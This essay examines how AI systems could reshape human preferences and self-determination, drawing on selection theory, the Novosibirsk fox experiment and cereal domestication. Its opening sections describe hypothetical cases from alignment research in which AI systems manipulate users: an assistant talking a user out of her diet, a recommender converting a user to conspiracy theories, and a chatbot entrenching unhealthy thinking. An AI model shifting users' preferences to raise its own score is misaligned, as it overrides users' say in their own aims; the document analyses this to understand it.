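# Keeping human self-determination when AI systems can shape people's traits and preferences

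## How selection changes a population, and how a person's preferences change

People have self-determination when they govern their own lives, individually or together, including how their aims change over time. The AI systems that serve people are one cause of changes in what they want. Yet most work on aligning AI systems with human wishes takes those wishes as given. In this work, engineers infer what people want and train a system to supply it. A recommender system, for example, picks what a person sees next on a video or news site. Its operator may score it by clicks, which depend on both the content and the person, so the easiest way to raise the score can be to change the person.

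*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes two imaginary cases. In the first, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. If its developers trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health may score better than keeping her to her diet. Alice would then be sincerely satisfied with a way of eating she had set out to avoid. In the second case, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first showing scores −100, but it also makes him like them, so each later showing scores +100. Over three or more steps, a system that maximizes the total score will turn Bob into someone who likes conspiracy theories, regardless of what he wanted at the start.

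A system has an influence incentive when changing what its users want improves its results by its own measure of success. This incentive can exist without anyone intending it. In Bob's case, it requires only a person whose preferences can change, a score based on what he wants at each moment, and a run long enough to make up for the first loss. If Bob had hated the first showing ten times as much, a short run would not have been enough.

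*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from single users to whole populations. Domesticated plants and animals are the best-documented examples of populations changed by surroundings that others created, and a few writers have asked whether AI could change people as people changed wolves. Jones (2026), in *Will You Be AI’s Pet?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London on 3 February, compared possible human futures with the lives of pet dogs, cats, reptiles, birds and fish. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, in Live Science's *AI could shrink our brains, evolutionary biologist predicts*, uses the unplanned selection that made dogs as a guide to how AI might affect human evolution, and adds that such forecasts are very likely to be wrong. How far the comparison applies to people depends on how selection works.

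### The breeder's equation

Selection is change in a population that happens because individuals with some heritable or copied traits leave more descendants or copies than others. For inherited traits that vary by degree, such as height, geneticists predict the change with the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, defines the selection differential, S, as the average trait value of the parents that selection favours minus the average of the whole parental generation. The response, R, is the average of the offspring minus that same parental average. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that is due to additive genetic differences, meaning gene effects that add up and so pass predictably from parent to child. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* describes h² as the fraction of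 the change within one generation that reaches the next. Differences with other causes, such as good feeding or luck, are not passed on.

In an invented example, wild animals near a village run away when a person comes within 100 metres, on average, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 20 metres. Bolder animals get more food from the village rubbish heap and raise more young. Counting each parent once for every offspring, the average parent runs at 80 metres, so S is 80 − 100, or −20 metres. If h² is 0.3, R is 0.3 × −20, or −6 metres. The next generation therefore runs at 94 metres on average, even though nobody in the village has bred the animals deliberately.

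The strength of selection is S measured in standard deviations, which makes it 1 in this example. If the heap had mattered less and the average parent had run at 98 metres, the strength would have been 0.1 and the response 0.6 metres. The response adds up over generations, so ten generations of the strong selection shorten the flight distance by 60 metres, and the weak selection takes a hundred generations to do the same. This requires selection to keep the same direction. *Greater climate change adaptation potential in populations of Quercus macrocarpa*, a study of oaks, points out that the sign of R follows the sign of S. Weak selection in a constant direction can therefore change a population more than strong selection that keeps reversing. If the villagers take up hunting in every other generation, and shy animals then leave more young, the gains cancel.

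Selection differentials and heritabilities measured in the wild can be small. In a red deer population studied for 45 years, females that gave birth earlier in the season had more offspring over their lives. *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* gives a selection differential of −1.37 days and a heritability of 0.17, which predict a shift of about a quarter of a day per generation and about a day and a half over the whole study. Selection was weaker among the females that people culled. Data from those females predict no shift distinguishable from zero, while data from females that died naturally predict a shift of two days. Culling can therefore alter selection on birth dates even if the people doing it pay no attention to those dates.

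Houchmandzadeh stresses that the equation relies on a bell-shaped distribution of the parents' genetic values, which nobody can observe directly. Heritability also belongs to one population in one environment, and it can fall as selection uses up the variation, so the straight line in the village example is an idealization. Experimenters therefore check the prediction against what happens. In *Artificial selection reveals complex genetic architecture of shoot branching*, researchers selected thale cress plants for ten generations, compared each generation with an unselected control, and plotted the accumulated response against the accumulated selection. The slope gave the heritability that the plants had actually shown. The one-trait equation also does not predict correlated responses, which are changes in unselected traits that are linked to a selected one.

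### What makes a population domestic

In the village example, people cause the animals to change, but nobody chooses which animals breed. Whether that is domestication depends on the definition. Del Savio and Mameli (2020), in *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution*, explain that Darwin equated domestication with selection by people. This selection could be methodical, when a breeder has a result in mind, or unconscious, when a keeper merely preserves the best animals and destroys the worst, but in both cases a person decides which animals reproduce. According to *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”*, human control of reproduction became the usual criterion in the later nineteenth century and survives in many modern definitions. The archaeozoologist Juliet Clutton-Brock, quoted in *Self domestication and the evolution of language*, added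 that people breed the animal in captivity for subsistence or profit and control its territory and food. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, compared about fifty published definitions on nine points, such as whether people must benefit and whether one party must control the other, and found no consensus.

*A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) leaves control and intention out of its definition. It defines domestication as the evolution of a nonhuman population in response to an anthropogenic niche, which is a set of conditions and resources that comes from human activity and on which the population lives. The paper reserves the word "domestic" for populations whose deaths would outnumber their births outside such a niche. These populations are at the far end of a five-step spectrum,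 which runs from populations that thrive only where people do not disturb them, through those that avoid, tolerate and exploit human disturbance, to those that require it.

They argue that domestication does not require human control. Between 76 and 83 percent of the world's dogs live outside direct human control. Dry rice farming attracted the red junglefowl, the ancestor of the chicken, more than 500 years before people regularly ate the birds. Control can also exist without domestication, since captive populations often die out unless people keep bringing in animals from outside.

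An AI system could domesticate people only by deciding who has children under the older definitions, but under the newer one it would be enough for people to live in certain surroundings for long enough. Lord and colleagues exclude people by definition, so the word "domestication" does not carry over, but the test of whether a population could still live without the niche does. A population that could not has an obligate dependence on the niche. For example, the milk-fermenting bacterium *Streptococcus thermophilus* has lost genes that it would need to live on sugars from other sources.

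Kohl (2025), in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, objects that a population can fail this test without evolving. When people fell old forests, birds that nest in tree holes may come to depend on nest boxes, though the birds themselves have not changed. Spengler and Oliveira, in *Response to: Towards a universal definition of ‘domestication’* (2026), make the same objection using the ginkgo and other plants that are extinct in the wild. These plants would count as domestic now, and as wild again if conservationists replanted them successfully.

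This is a good objection to the word "domestic". It also makes the test sharper, because a population that fails may have lost either an ability or the other place where it could live. The birds could go back to an old forest if they had one, but the milk bacterium would need new genes. Lost abilities do sometimes return, as they did in Australia's dingoes, which descend from domestic dogs but evolved to live without people. The same distinction applies to human dependence. Someone who can no longer find the way without a phone has lost a skill. Practice will not help someone who carries cash in a town where no shop accepts it, because they have lost the setting in which their skill was useful.

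### Genes, culture and learning

People can change in three ways, which differ greatly in speed. The slowest is genetic change over generations. *Estimating the human mutation rate from autozygous segments* cites an estimate that the average interval between human generations is between 26 and 30 years. The interval varies little with way of life. *Ancient DNA reveals a family ossuary and long-distance migration* gives mothers' average age at childbirth as 27.3 years in industrialized nations and 25.6 among hunter-gatherers. At 28 years a generation, the ten generations of strong selection in the village example would take 280 years in people, and the hundred generations of weak selection would take 2,800 years.

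Culture, meaning the practices, beliefs and skills that people learn from one another, changes faster than biology. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* compared rates of cultural change in the archaeological record with rates of biological change. Both appear slower when measured over longer intervals, but cultural change was still significantly faster after correcting for this. Its pace varies enormously, though. Farming and cities spread over thousands of years, as *Schrödinger’s What is Life?* notes, while new electronic gadgets spread within months.

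Learning within one life can be faster still. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review the psychological evidence. Wording alone can shift a choice, as when people favour a medical treatment more after hearing its survival rate than after hearing its death rate, although the odds are identical. After making a choice, people tend to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, mostly when their first preference was weak or uncertain. Other shifts take decades, such as older people's growing concern with close relationships. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) estimates that people and organizations take days to years to adjust to a newly deployed AI system. It also describes a less visible effect on people who form their habits in a world that already contains the system, such as students who have always had an AI tutor. The abilities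 users bring to the next system are then partly a product of the last one.

Only genetic change is selection on people in the strict sense. Some people leave more descendants than others, so the population changes even if no individual does. Cultural selection acts on practices, which spread or die out. For example, text messages can replace letters without letter-writers having fewer children. Heritability (h²) has no direct counterpart in cultural selection, because people can pick up a practice from anyone and drop it again. In learning, the same person changes over time. This change is called shaping when exposure or reward causes it.

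Researchers who study animals have had to make the same distinction. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* recounts that an influential definition of domestication by the ethologist Edward Price included both genetic change and the effects of an animal's own experience. A later definition excluded the effects of experience because every captive animal undergoes them. A wild animal that gets used to its keeper is tame, but its young do not inherit that tameness.

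The channels can also combine. Kanwal and Tran cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that the conditions of early life form people's core values, and that a society's values shift as younger generations replace older ones. This can happen without any adult changing their values or any gene becoming more common. It is still worth asking about strength, direction and duration, meaning how much more the surroundings reward one response than another, whether they keep rewarding the same one, and for how long. But the breeder's equation can't use these answers for culture and learning, and a rate measured in animals can't tell us the rate for people.

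### Preference, agency and self-determination

A preference is a disposition to favour one thing over another. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: momentary wants, goals that serve a further end, commitments tied to a person's sense of who they are, and general values. These layers can conflict. Alice's order for fast food expresses a preference, and so does her earlier instruction to refuse it. A system that has only clicks as evidence will mostly detect momentary wants.

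Agency is the capacity to form aims, choose among real options and act on the choice. People can have agency without doing everything themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who holds authority. It counts a loss of agency as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. So a population that could not live without its niche can still have agency. For example, most city dwellers could not feed themselves, but they can change suppliers and vote on food law.

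However, a formal right to intervene is not enough. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* adds that people need the skills, information and mental engagement to use it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study with 272 experts, gives a broader definition that includes feeling disempowered among the possible results of lost agency. But feelings are an unreliable gauge of lost agency, as Alice's contentment shows.

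Self-determination requires a say in how one's aims change, as well as agency. After his conversion, Bob still chooses what to watch and enjoys what he chooses, but he had no say in coming to enjoy it. AI systems can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping a person's preferences from changing. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot that its developers trained to please him as he was at the outset. If he approved of unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot would go on encouraging them, even where he would otherwise have come to question them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* warns that widely used systems could have the same effect on a whole society if they anchor people to the values they used to hold. Self-determination must therefore allow preferences to change, but philosophers of autonomy disagree about which changes are a person's own.

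People can also lose self-determination collectively while each of them keeps making choices. For example, shoppers in a town who pay by card each choose what is more convenient that day. Once the last shop stops taking cash, nobody can use it there, even though the town never decided to give it up.

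## Foxes bred for tameness

The best-known experiment on selection for behaviour began in 1959 at the Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk, Siberia. The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev suspected that the first domestic animals differed from their wild relatives mainly in how well they tolerated people, and that their other unusual traits came along with this tolerance. To test this, he bred foxes for tameness alone, using silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox kept on fur farms. Lyudmila Trut continued the work after Belyaev died in 1985. By early 2017 the experiment had run for 58 generations, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*.

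### The test and the breeding rule

*Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) reports that the breeding experiment began with 30 male foxes and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia and already tamer than wild foxes. Every month until a pup is six or seven months old, an experimenter offers it food by hand while trying to stroke it. When the fox reaches sexual maturity about a month later, the researchers assign it to a class based on its tameness. Class III foxes flee or bite, Class II foxes put up with handling, and Class I foxes wag their tails and whine at people. In the sixth generation, the researchers had to add a higher class, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimper for attention and lick people as dogs do.

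By the 1990s no more than 4 or 5 percent of the males and about 20 percent of the females had offspring. The keepers did not train the foxes, which spent most of their lives in cages and met people only briefly. Differences in tameness would therefore reflect their genes more than their experience.

The institute compared the tame line with unselected farm foxes. But calm foxes are easier to handle, so even an ordinary farm selects a little for tameness, and the institute therefore also bred a second line for aggression. *Genetics of behavior in the silver fox* (Kukekova, Temnykh and colleagues, 2011) describes the scoring, which runs from 0 to 4 in the tame line and from 0 to −4 in the aggressive one. Very soon the two lines no longer overlapped. In the 1970s researchers swapped newborn pups between tame and aggressive mothers and transplanted embryos from one line to the other. They found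 that the difference was inherited and that neither upbringing nor the womb had a large effect.

### Forecast and outcome

Trut's group estimated that genes account for about 35 percent of the variation in foxes' defensive reactions to an experimenter. If that figure is the heritability, the breeder's equation can be used to predict how much tameness increases per generation. Suppose that tameness follows a bell curve and that exactly the tamest 5 percent of males and 20 percent of females breed. The chosen males then average 2.1 standard deviations above the mean and the chosen females 1.4. Each sex supplies half the inheritance, so the strength of selection is the average of the two, about 1.7. The predicted increase is 0.35 × 1.7, or about 0.6 standard deviations per generation.

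Trut gives the share of elite foxes instead of average scores, but the share can be converted into an average if the spread of tameness stays constant. For example, when 18 percent of foxes qualify as elite, the average fox is 0.9 standard deviations below the elite threshold. The table below also assumes that one fox in a thousand would have qualified at the start.

| Generation | Elite share | Average fox relative to the threshold, in standard deviations | Forecast |
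|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% (assumed) | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| 10 | 18% | −0.9 | +3.0 |
| 20 | 35% | −0.4 | +9 |
| 30–35 | 70–80% | +0.5 to +0.8 | +15 to +18 |

Under the forecast, nearly every fox would have been elite by the tenth generation. The average moved about 2.2 standard deviations in that time, roughly a third of the predicted distance, and then only about 0.5 in the next ten generations. Of these two measured shifts, only the 2.2 depends on the guess about the starting share of elite foxes.

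Several things probably slowed the response. The low breeding shares come from the experiment's later years, and early selection may have been milder. To limit inbreeding, the researchers also brought in foxes from commercial farms, which would have lowered average tameness. The test also distinguishes less between foxes as they become tamer. If 75 percent of foxes are elite and the breeders cannot rank them any further, selection has a strength of only about 0.4, however few of them are bred. Variation shrank too. The University of Illinois' *History of The Fox Domestication Project* notes that the tame line varied little in behaviour from 1985 on.

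The aggressive line levelled off as well. Trut, Kharlamova and colleagues, in *On selection of foxes for enhanced aggressiveness and its correlated implications*, found an obvious response in the first 12 generations and no change in the average score for the rest of the 35-year period. Yet both lines still hold significant genetic diversity, according to *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*. Either the useful variation ran out in the genes that affect aggression, or the scale cannot score a fox as more hostile than one that attacks on sight. The equation correctly predicted the direction of change, but the rate of change in one generation is a poor guide to the rate over the next thirty.

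### Floppy ears and white patches

Darwin had noticed that many kinds of domestic mammal share features that are rare in the wild, such as drooping ears, patchy coats and curled tails. Biologists now call these features the domestication syndrome. To explain them, Belyaev proposed that the genes governing an animal's hormones and brain chemistry also control the timing of its development. Selecting for tameness would therefore disturb development in similar ways in different species, and the shared features would be correlated responses.

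Much of what Trut reports fits this account. White patches appeared in the eighth to tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and rolled tails. After 12 generations the tame foxes' resting level of corticosteroids, which are stress hormones, was little more than half the control group's, and after 28 to 30 generations it had halved again. Tame pups first showed fear at nine weeks or later, compared with six weeks in other foxes. Timing could also explain some of the visible features. Newborn fox pups normally have floppy ears, and a gene behind the white patches delays the movement of future pigment cells through the embryo by about two days. But most of the new features remained rare, occurring in between a few foxes in 100 and a few in 10,000.

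The main challenge concerns the foxes' origin. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces them to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where farmers had bred foxes since the 1880s. In 1928 a promoter of the fur trade supplied 65 pairs from the island to found a Russian industry. The island's breeders had deliberately selected for white markings. Photographs from Canadian farms show foxes feeding calmly beside a man, as well as an adult fox with white spots and one floppy ear. The experiment did not create such features, though it may have made them more common.

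The same paper sets three conditions for counting a feature as part of the syndrome. The feature must appear or spread when selection for tameness starts, it must be more common in the selected population, and within that population tamer animals must be more likely to have it. None of the fox features met all three. White patches occurred in 12 percent of selected foxes and 1 percent of unselected ones, but ears that stayed floppy for longer than usual occurred in 0.23 percent of selected foxes and 0.17 percent of unselected ones. Nobody had published data linking any of these features to tameness in individual foxes. Each line also descends from few animals, so chance alone could have made one more spotted than the other.

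Skulls show a similar pattern. Kistner, Zink and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, measured 73 skulls from the tame line, the unselected line and wild foxes of eastern Canada and Maine. The wild skulls differed from either farmed group about three times as much as the farmed groups differed from each other. Wild foxes also had about 7 percent more room for the brain relative to skull size. The study cannot separate the effects of decades of farm breeding from the direct effects of growing up in a cage, but it shows that unselected farm foxes are a bad stand-in for wild ones. Lindberg, Björnerfeldt and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for tameness modulates the expression of heme related genes*, report that life in captivity also affected gene activity in the brain much more than selection for tameness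 did.

Defenders of the syndrome can fairly reply that finding it in the founding foxes is not evidence against its existence. Gleeson and Wilson (2023) attribute this argument to Zeder in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*. Farm life may have selected for tameness long before Belyaev did. Capture alone can also be highly selective. Of 50 wild otters that Trut's group caught, only eight contributed to the next generation. But the Canadian history does undercut the claim that the Novosibirsk experiment proved what causes the syndrome.

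There are now two competing explanations. One involves neural crest cells, which travel through the early embryo and give rise to pigment cells and parts of the face and stress system. Its supporters think that selection for tameness weakens the stress system by disturbing these cells, and that this disturbance also causes the other features. Gleeson and Wilson argue instead that domestication disrupts the way animals reproduce. Males no longer have to beat rivals or win over females in the same way, while females have different food supplies, fewer or different predators and more stress. Similar changes in selection would then produce similar animals without a shared genetic cause.

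The neural crest account predicts that tameness and white patches should occur together, but Lord and colleagues point out that they do not in crosses of rats selected for tameness. The reproductive account explains differences between wild and farmed foxes better than differences between the tame and unselected lines, since people fed both lines and arranged the matings in both. Neither explanation has prevailed, but the dispute does not change the findings that tameness in these foxes is partly heritable, that strong selection changed it within about ten generations, and that stress hormones and the onset of fear changed with it.

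Selection would change people much more slowly, because human generations are far longer than a fox's and no society limits fatherhood to a twentieth of its men, chosen by a single test. The foxes are more useful for studying how much of an animal stays the same when selection changes one part of its behaviour.

### Junglefowl bred for fear and for calm

Agnvall and Jensen (2016), in *Effects of Divergent Selection for Fear of Humans on Behaviour in Red Junglefowl*, studied this question in the ancestor of the chicken. They crossed birds from two zoo populations and tested each bird at 12 weeks by having a person walk up and try to touch it. The most fearful birds founded one line and the least fearful another, while birds with intermediate scores mated at random. After five generations, the average fear scores were 3.6 in the high-fear line, 3.2 in the unselected birds and 2.5 in the low-fear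 line.

The researchers then gave 112 birds of the fifth generation other tests. The lines did not differ in how often they pecked for hidden mealworms or moved between food sources, or overall in how long they spent near unfamiliar birds, although low-fear males spent less time there than low-fear females. The lines did differ in how often they stood alert after a model hawk passed overhead, but their founding parents had already differed in this way. The researchers had expected more change, because an earlier study of the same population had found strong genetic correlations between fear of people and several of these behaviours. The birds' bodies had changed more. Low-fear junglefowl were larger at hatching, grew faster and had a higher resting metabolism.

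Five generations is a short trial, and the zoo birds probably had some domestic chicken ancestry. Selection on fear can also have wider effects in other species. A 2025 European Food Safety Authority opinion, *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, describes farmed mink that researchers bred for confidence with people for ten generations. These mink were also bolder towards new objects, new food and unfamiliar mink.

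### Motives without an outlet

Some farm animals have been bred for much longer. The same opinion reviews comparisons between domestic animals and their living wild relatives, and concludes that domestication mostly shifts the threshold at which a behaviour starts, without removing the behaviour. Domestic pigs and chickens are less active and less watchful than their wild counterparts, and they tolerate strangers better. Yet after thousands of years of breeding, sows still have a strong drive to build nests, and hens to perch and bathe in dust. Farmed Arctic foxes that researchers moved to semi-natural enclosures raised their young much as wild ones do, with both parents taking part.

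An animal can keep a motive after the conditions that once satisfied it are gone. Hens on a wire floor, for example, go through the movements of dust-bathing without any dust. The experts treat a behaviour as a need if animals fare worse when they cannot perform it, and by that standard they found that domestication has left the needs of farmed animals largely unaffected. Breeding foxes to be calm around their keepers does not give them anywhere to dig, and the experts concluded that current cages leave no way to prevent or substantially reduce the harm from being unable to explore and forage.

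An animal may keep wanting what its ancestors wanted but have no way to act on it. It is then not free, because agency requires real options. Its frustration can also be hard to see. Many caged carnivores pace, but some respond to poor conditions by becoming listless, so the opinion does not treat an absence of abnormal behaviour as proof of good welfare. Selective breeding reduced repetitive behaviour such as pacing in one mink population, but the experts advise against relying on this and recommend changing the housing that causes the behaviour.

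## Maize and other cereals under weak selection

Maize descends from teosinte, a wild grass native to Mexico. A teosinte plant has many long branches with small ears, and a hard case encloses each grain. A maize plant has a single stalk with a few large ears. Its grains have no case and are typically about ten times larger than teosinte's, according to *Maize Endosperm Development*. Farmers in the Mexican lowlands began to domesticate teosinte about 9,000 years ago. Biologists know of no other crop that looks so different from its wild ancestor, yet the selection that produced maize was, on average, far weaker than in the fox experiment.

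### How weak the selection was

For *A conserved genetic architecture among populations of the maize progenitor, teosinte* (2021), Chen, Samayoa and colleagues collected teosinte in four Mexican states and traditional maize from near each site. They bred from ten plants per population and grew almost 10,000 offspring in adjacent plots in Florida. They used DNA markers to determine how closely the plants were related, which let them estimate the heritability of 16 traits, including height, flowering date and ear size. They then used the breeder's equation in reverse to calculate the strength of selection in an average generation from each trait's heritability, how far it had moved, and an assumed 4,500 or 9,000 generations of change.

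The results ranged from about 0.0003, for traits such as flowering date and height, to 0.02 for ear diameter. These values are at the low end of those that biologists have measured in wild species. If ear diameter follows a bell curve, a farmer would produce a selection strength of 0.02 by sowing seed from all but the seven plants in every 1,000 with the thinnest ears. A strength of 0.0003 would mean rejecting only seven in every 100,000.

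The teosinte traits had an average heritability of 0.38, so selection at a strength of 0.02 moves a trait by 0.38 × 0.02, or 0.0076, standard deviations per generation. If heritability stays constant, the trait moves one standard deviation in about 130 generations and 34 standard deviations in 4,500 generations. At a strength of 0.0003, one standard deviation takes about 8,800 generations. Maize has a new generation every year, but in people 130 generations would take about 3,700 years.

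These strengths are averages over thousands of years. A century of strong selection followed by a long pause could give the same average, so selection may not always have been weak, though weak selection would have been enough. The lowest figures may not reflect selection. Chen and colleagues could not rule out, for example, that maize and teosinte came to differ by chance in how many days they take to produce silks.

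Archaeological finds preserve some of the stages in between. *Long and attenuated* (Fuller, 2017) reports that the grains of einkorn, an early wheat, became about 50 percent broader between 9725 and 6550 BC and have not broadened since. The average change was 0.0041 standard deviations per generation. If grain breadth in einkorn was as heritable as the average teosinte trait, and if selection caused the whole change, the strength of selection was about 0.01.

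### Variation that selection used up

Heritability fell between teosinte and maize. The average across the 16 traits dropped from 0.38 to 0.19, and the figure for ear diameter dropped from 0.68 to 0.06. Selection lowers heritability because it makes favoured gene variants more common until every plant carries them, and those genes then no longer contribute to differences between plants. Much of the remaining genetic variation in ear diameter comes from how a plant's two copies of a gene combine, and these combinations do not pass predictably from parent to offspring.

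As a result, the same selection now changes maize much more slowly. At a strength of 0.02, ear diameter would move one standard deviation in about 74 generations with teosinte's heritability, but in about 830 with maize's. Lower heritability slows change in both directions, so farmers who began to favour thin ears would also get a slow response. A full return to the wild form might need variants that maize no longer has, which would have to come from new mutations or another population.

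According to Popular Science's *Love corn?*, maize crossed with a wild relative, a teosinte from the Mexican highlands, about 5,000 years after its domestication and gained variation that helped it live in the cold. The cross was possible only because teosinte was still growing wild.

Allaby, Ware and Kistler (2018), in *A re‐evaluation of the domestication bottleneck from archaeogenomic evidence*, found no sharp early fall in diversity in ancient genomes of maize, barley and sorghum. Geneticists have often attributed crops' low diversity to such a fall, or bottleneck, when the first farmers took seed from a few wild plants. In sorghum, diversity declined at a nearly constant rate instead. A population can therefore lose much of its capacity to change without an obvious loss in any one generation.

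Learned traits are different, because learning does not use up genetic variation. People who have given up a craft can take it up again within a few years, if someone still practises it or has left good instructions. A group that never gave the craft up is their counterpart to wild teosinte.

### Traits that hold each other back

A trait can also resist selection because of its links to other traits. Two traits have a genetic covariance when the same genes, or genes that plants tend to inherit together, affect both. Geneticists then replace the breeder's equation with a version for many traits:

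R = Gβ

Here β lists how strongly selection acts directly on each trait, and R lists each trait's response. G is a table of the heritable variation in each trait and the covariance between each pair of traits.

In an invented example, ear size and days to flowering each have a heritable variance of 0.4, and their covariance is 0.3, so plants with larger ears tend to flower later. Selection of 0.02 for larger ears, with no selection on flowering, increases ear size by 0.4 × 0.02, or 0.008, per generation. It also delays flowering by 0.3 × 0.02, or 0.006. If frost kills late plants, so that selection of 0.02 also acts against late flowering, ear size increases by only 0.008 − 0.006, or 0.002. Farmers favour large ears as much as before, but progress is a quarter as fast because plants with larger ears tend to flower later and are therefore more likely to die in the frost.

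The line of least resistance is the combination of traits with the most heritable variation, which in this example is larger ears with later flowering. This combination has seven times as much heritable variation as larger ears with earlier flowering, so a population can evolve much faster along the line than across it.

Chen and colleagues calculated the angle between teosinte's line of least resistance and the direction in which domestication changed the plant. It was 66.3 degrees, on a scale from 0 (the two coincide) to 90 (they are unrelated). The researchers interpret this as a strong constraint, but the angle alone is weak evidence for one. With 16 traits, a direction picked at random would be about 78 degrees from the line on average, so domestication followed the line more closely than would be expected by chance.

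They also recalculated the angle leaving out one trait at a time, and found that links involving flowering time and plant size had mostly held domestication back, while links among the ear and grain traits had helped it. Longer ears have room for more grains, so selection for either would have increased the other. Measured from maize's own line of least resistance, the angle is 80.4 degrees. One likely reason the angle is so wide is that the variants with helpful links spread to all the plants first, leaving the unhelpful ones. If so, the same selection met more resistance as domestication went on.

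### The cost of selection

A variant can spread by selection only if individuals without it die early or leave fewer offspring. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane argued in 1957 that this limits how many traits a breeder can change at once.

Allaby, Fuller and Kitchen (2014), in *The limits of selection under plant domestication*, estimated the limit by simulating populations of 1,000 plants. Each plant had a number of loci, or positions in the genome, where a favoured variant could arise. Lacking the variant at one locus reduced a plant's chance of survival by a fraction s, called the selection coefficient. This is a different measure from the strength of selection on a trait. A plant that lacked the variants at k loci survived with probability (1 − s)^k. In the more cautious version of the model, a population could grow by at most half in each generation. At the start, when almost no plant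 has any of the variants, numbers therefore hold steady only if

1.5 × (1 − s)^k ≥ 1

This is true for only one locus with s at 0.3, three with s at 0.1, and 80 with s at 0.005. The simulations gave nearly the same results. At 0.005, populations began to die out beyond 80 to 83 loci, and adding one to five loci usually turned certain survival into certain extinction. When one locus was selected at 0.3, populations could survive selection on only four to six others at 0.01. A population can thus survive more total selection when the selection is weak and spread over many genes than when it is strong and concentrated on a few.

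Farmers would give up on a crop well before it died out. Allaby and colleagues guess that they would tolerate a fall to 60 or 70 percent of the original numbers, which limits selection to between 50 and 100 loci at a time. That is close to the few dozen loci that geneticists have identified in wheat and sunflower, but more than 1,000 maize genes show signs of selection. In *The genetic architecture of the maize progenitor, teosinte*, Chen, Samayoa and colleagues (2020) could trace only a quarter of the heritable variation to particular places in the genome, and they attribute most of the change in the plant's form to very many genes with very small effects. These findings can fit the limit if selection on each gene was even weaker, or if it acted on different genes at different times. The limit also assumes that selection adds to the deaths that would occur anyway. Where most seedlings die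 for lack of room, selection may only change which ones die, in which case it reduces the crop's numbers less.

This limit does not apply to shaping within a lifetime. A system can change people's tastes without anyone dying or remaining childless. It can act on everyone and on many tastes at once, but it is limited by people's time, attention and willingness to keep using it.

Covariance has a rough counterpart in people, because preferences also come in bundles. Someone may keep to a religious diet partly because giving it up would strain their ties with family and friends. An advertiser who wants to change that person's lunch then has to overcome those ties as well as a taste in food. But these links depend on reasons and relationships, which can change within a few years. The links can also speed up change, as when someone joins a new circle of friends and adopts many of its tastes at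 once.

### Seeds that no longer fall

Wild cereals sow themselves by shattering. When the grain ripens, a thin layer of cells at its base, called the abscission layer, gives way and the ear falls apart. *Seed shattering* (Dong and Wang, 2015) describes this as essential to reproduction in wild plants and a major cause of lost yield in crops. In wild wheat, the pieces are shaped like arrowheads, which helps them get through dead leaves into the soil, away from ants and rodents.

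A mutation can stop the ear from breaking up. In the wild, a plant with this mutation leaves few descendants because its grain stays on the stalk. In a harvested field it has an advantage, because much of the other plants' ripe grain has fallen by the time people arrive, and the mutant supplies more than its share of what they carry home. If they sow some of that grain, mutants will be more common in next year's field, even if nobody has noticed that some ears hold together.

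The mutants' advantage depends on what people do with the grain. If people eat the whole harvest and let the stand resow itself from fallen grain, they remove the mutants and leave the shattering plants to reproduce. Doebley (2006) therefore considers the switch to sowing gathered seed a key step in domestication. Harvest time also matters, because people who cut the ears while green collect both kinds equally.

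Once nearly every plant keeps its grain, the crop depends on people to sow it. It has lost the ability to spread its own seed, so it fails the test of whether a population could live without its niche. Each harvest changes the next field only slightly, and the harm shows only if people stop sowing. Fuller, Denham and colleagues (2025), in *Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants*, argue that no community could have fully anticipated effects that built up over millennia. The loss is not always complete. *The complex geography of domestication of the African rice Oryza glaberrima* reports that the mutations that prevent shattering are still not universal in several cultivated varieties, and that some inland plants still drop much of their grain. Such a population keeps the variation it would need to sow itself again.

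### Slow or fast, deliberate or not

Researchers disagree about how long domestication took and whether people intended it. Gordon Hillman and Stuart Davies found in trial harvests of wild wheat that selection against shattering could be strong, with a coefficient as high as 0.6. They estimated that people could have domesticated einkorn in 20 to 200 years. *Using archaeogenomic and computational approaches to unravel the history of local adaptation* (Allaby, Gutaker and colleagues, 2015) cites coefficients of about 0.003 from archaeological remains. In a self-fertilizing cereal where one plant in 1,000 keeps its grain, such plants would make up half the field after about eight generations with a coefficient of 0.6, but only after about 2,300 with a coefficient of 0.003.

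The evidence for slow change comes largely from the scars left where pieces of an ear broke away. An ear that shatters leaves smooth scars, while one that has to be threshed leaves rough ones. At sites in the Near East, rough scars gradually became dominant over two or three thousand years. *Rice Domestication Revealed by Reduced Shattering of Archaeological rice* describes a similar process in China's lower Yangtze valley, where non-shattering rice was dominant by 7,000 years ago.

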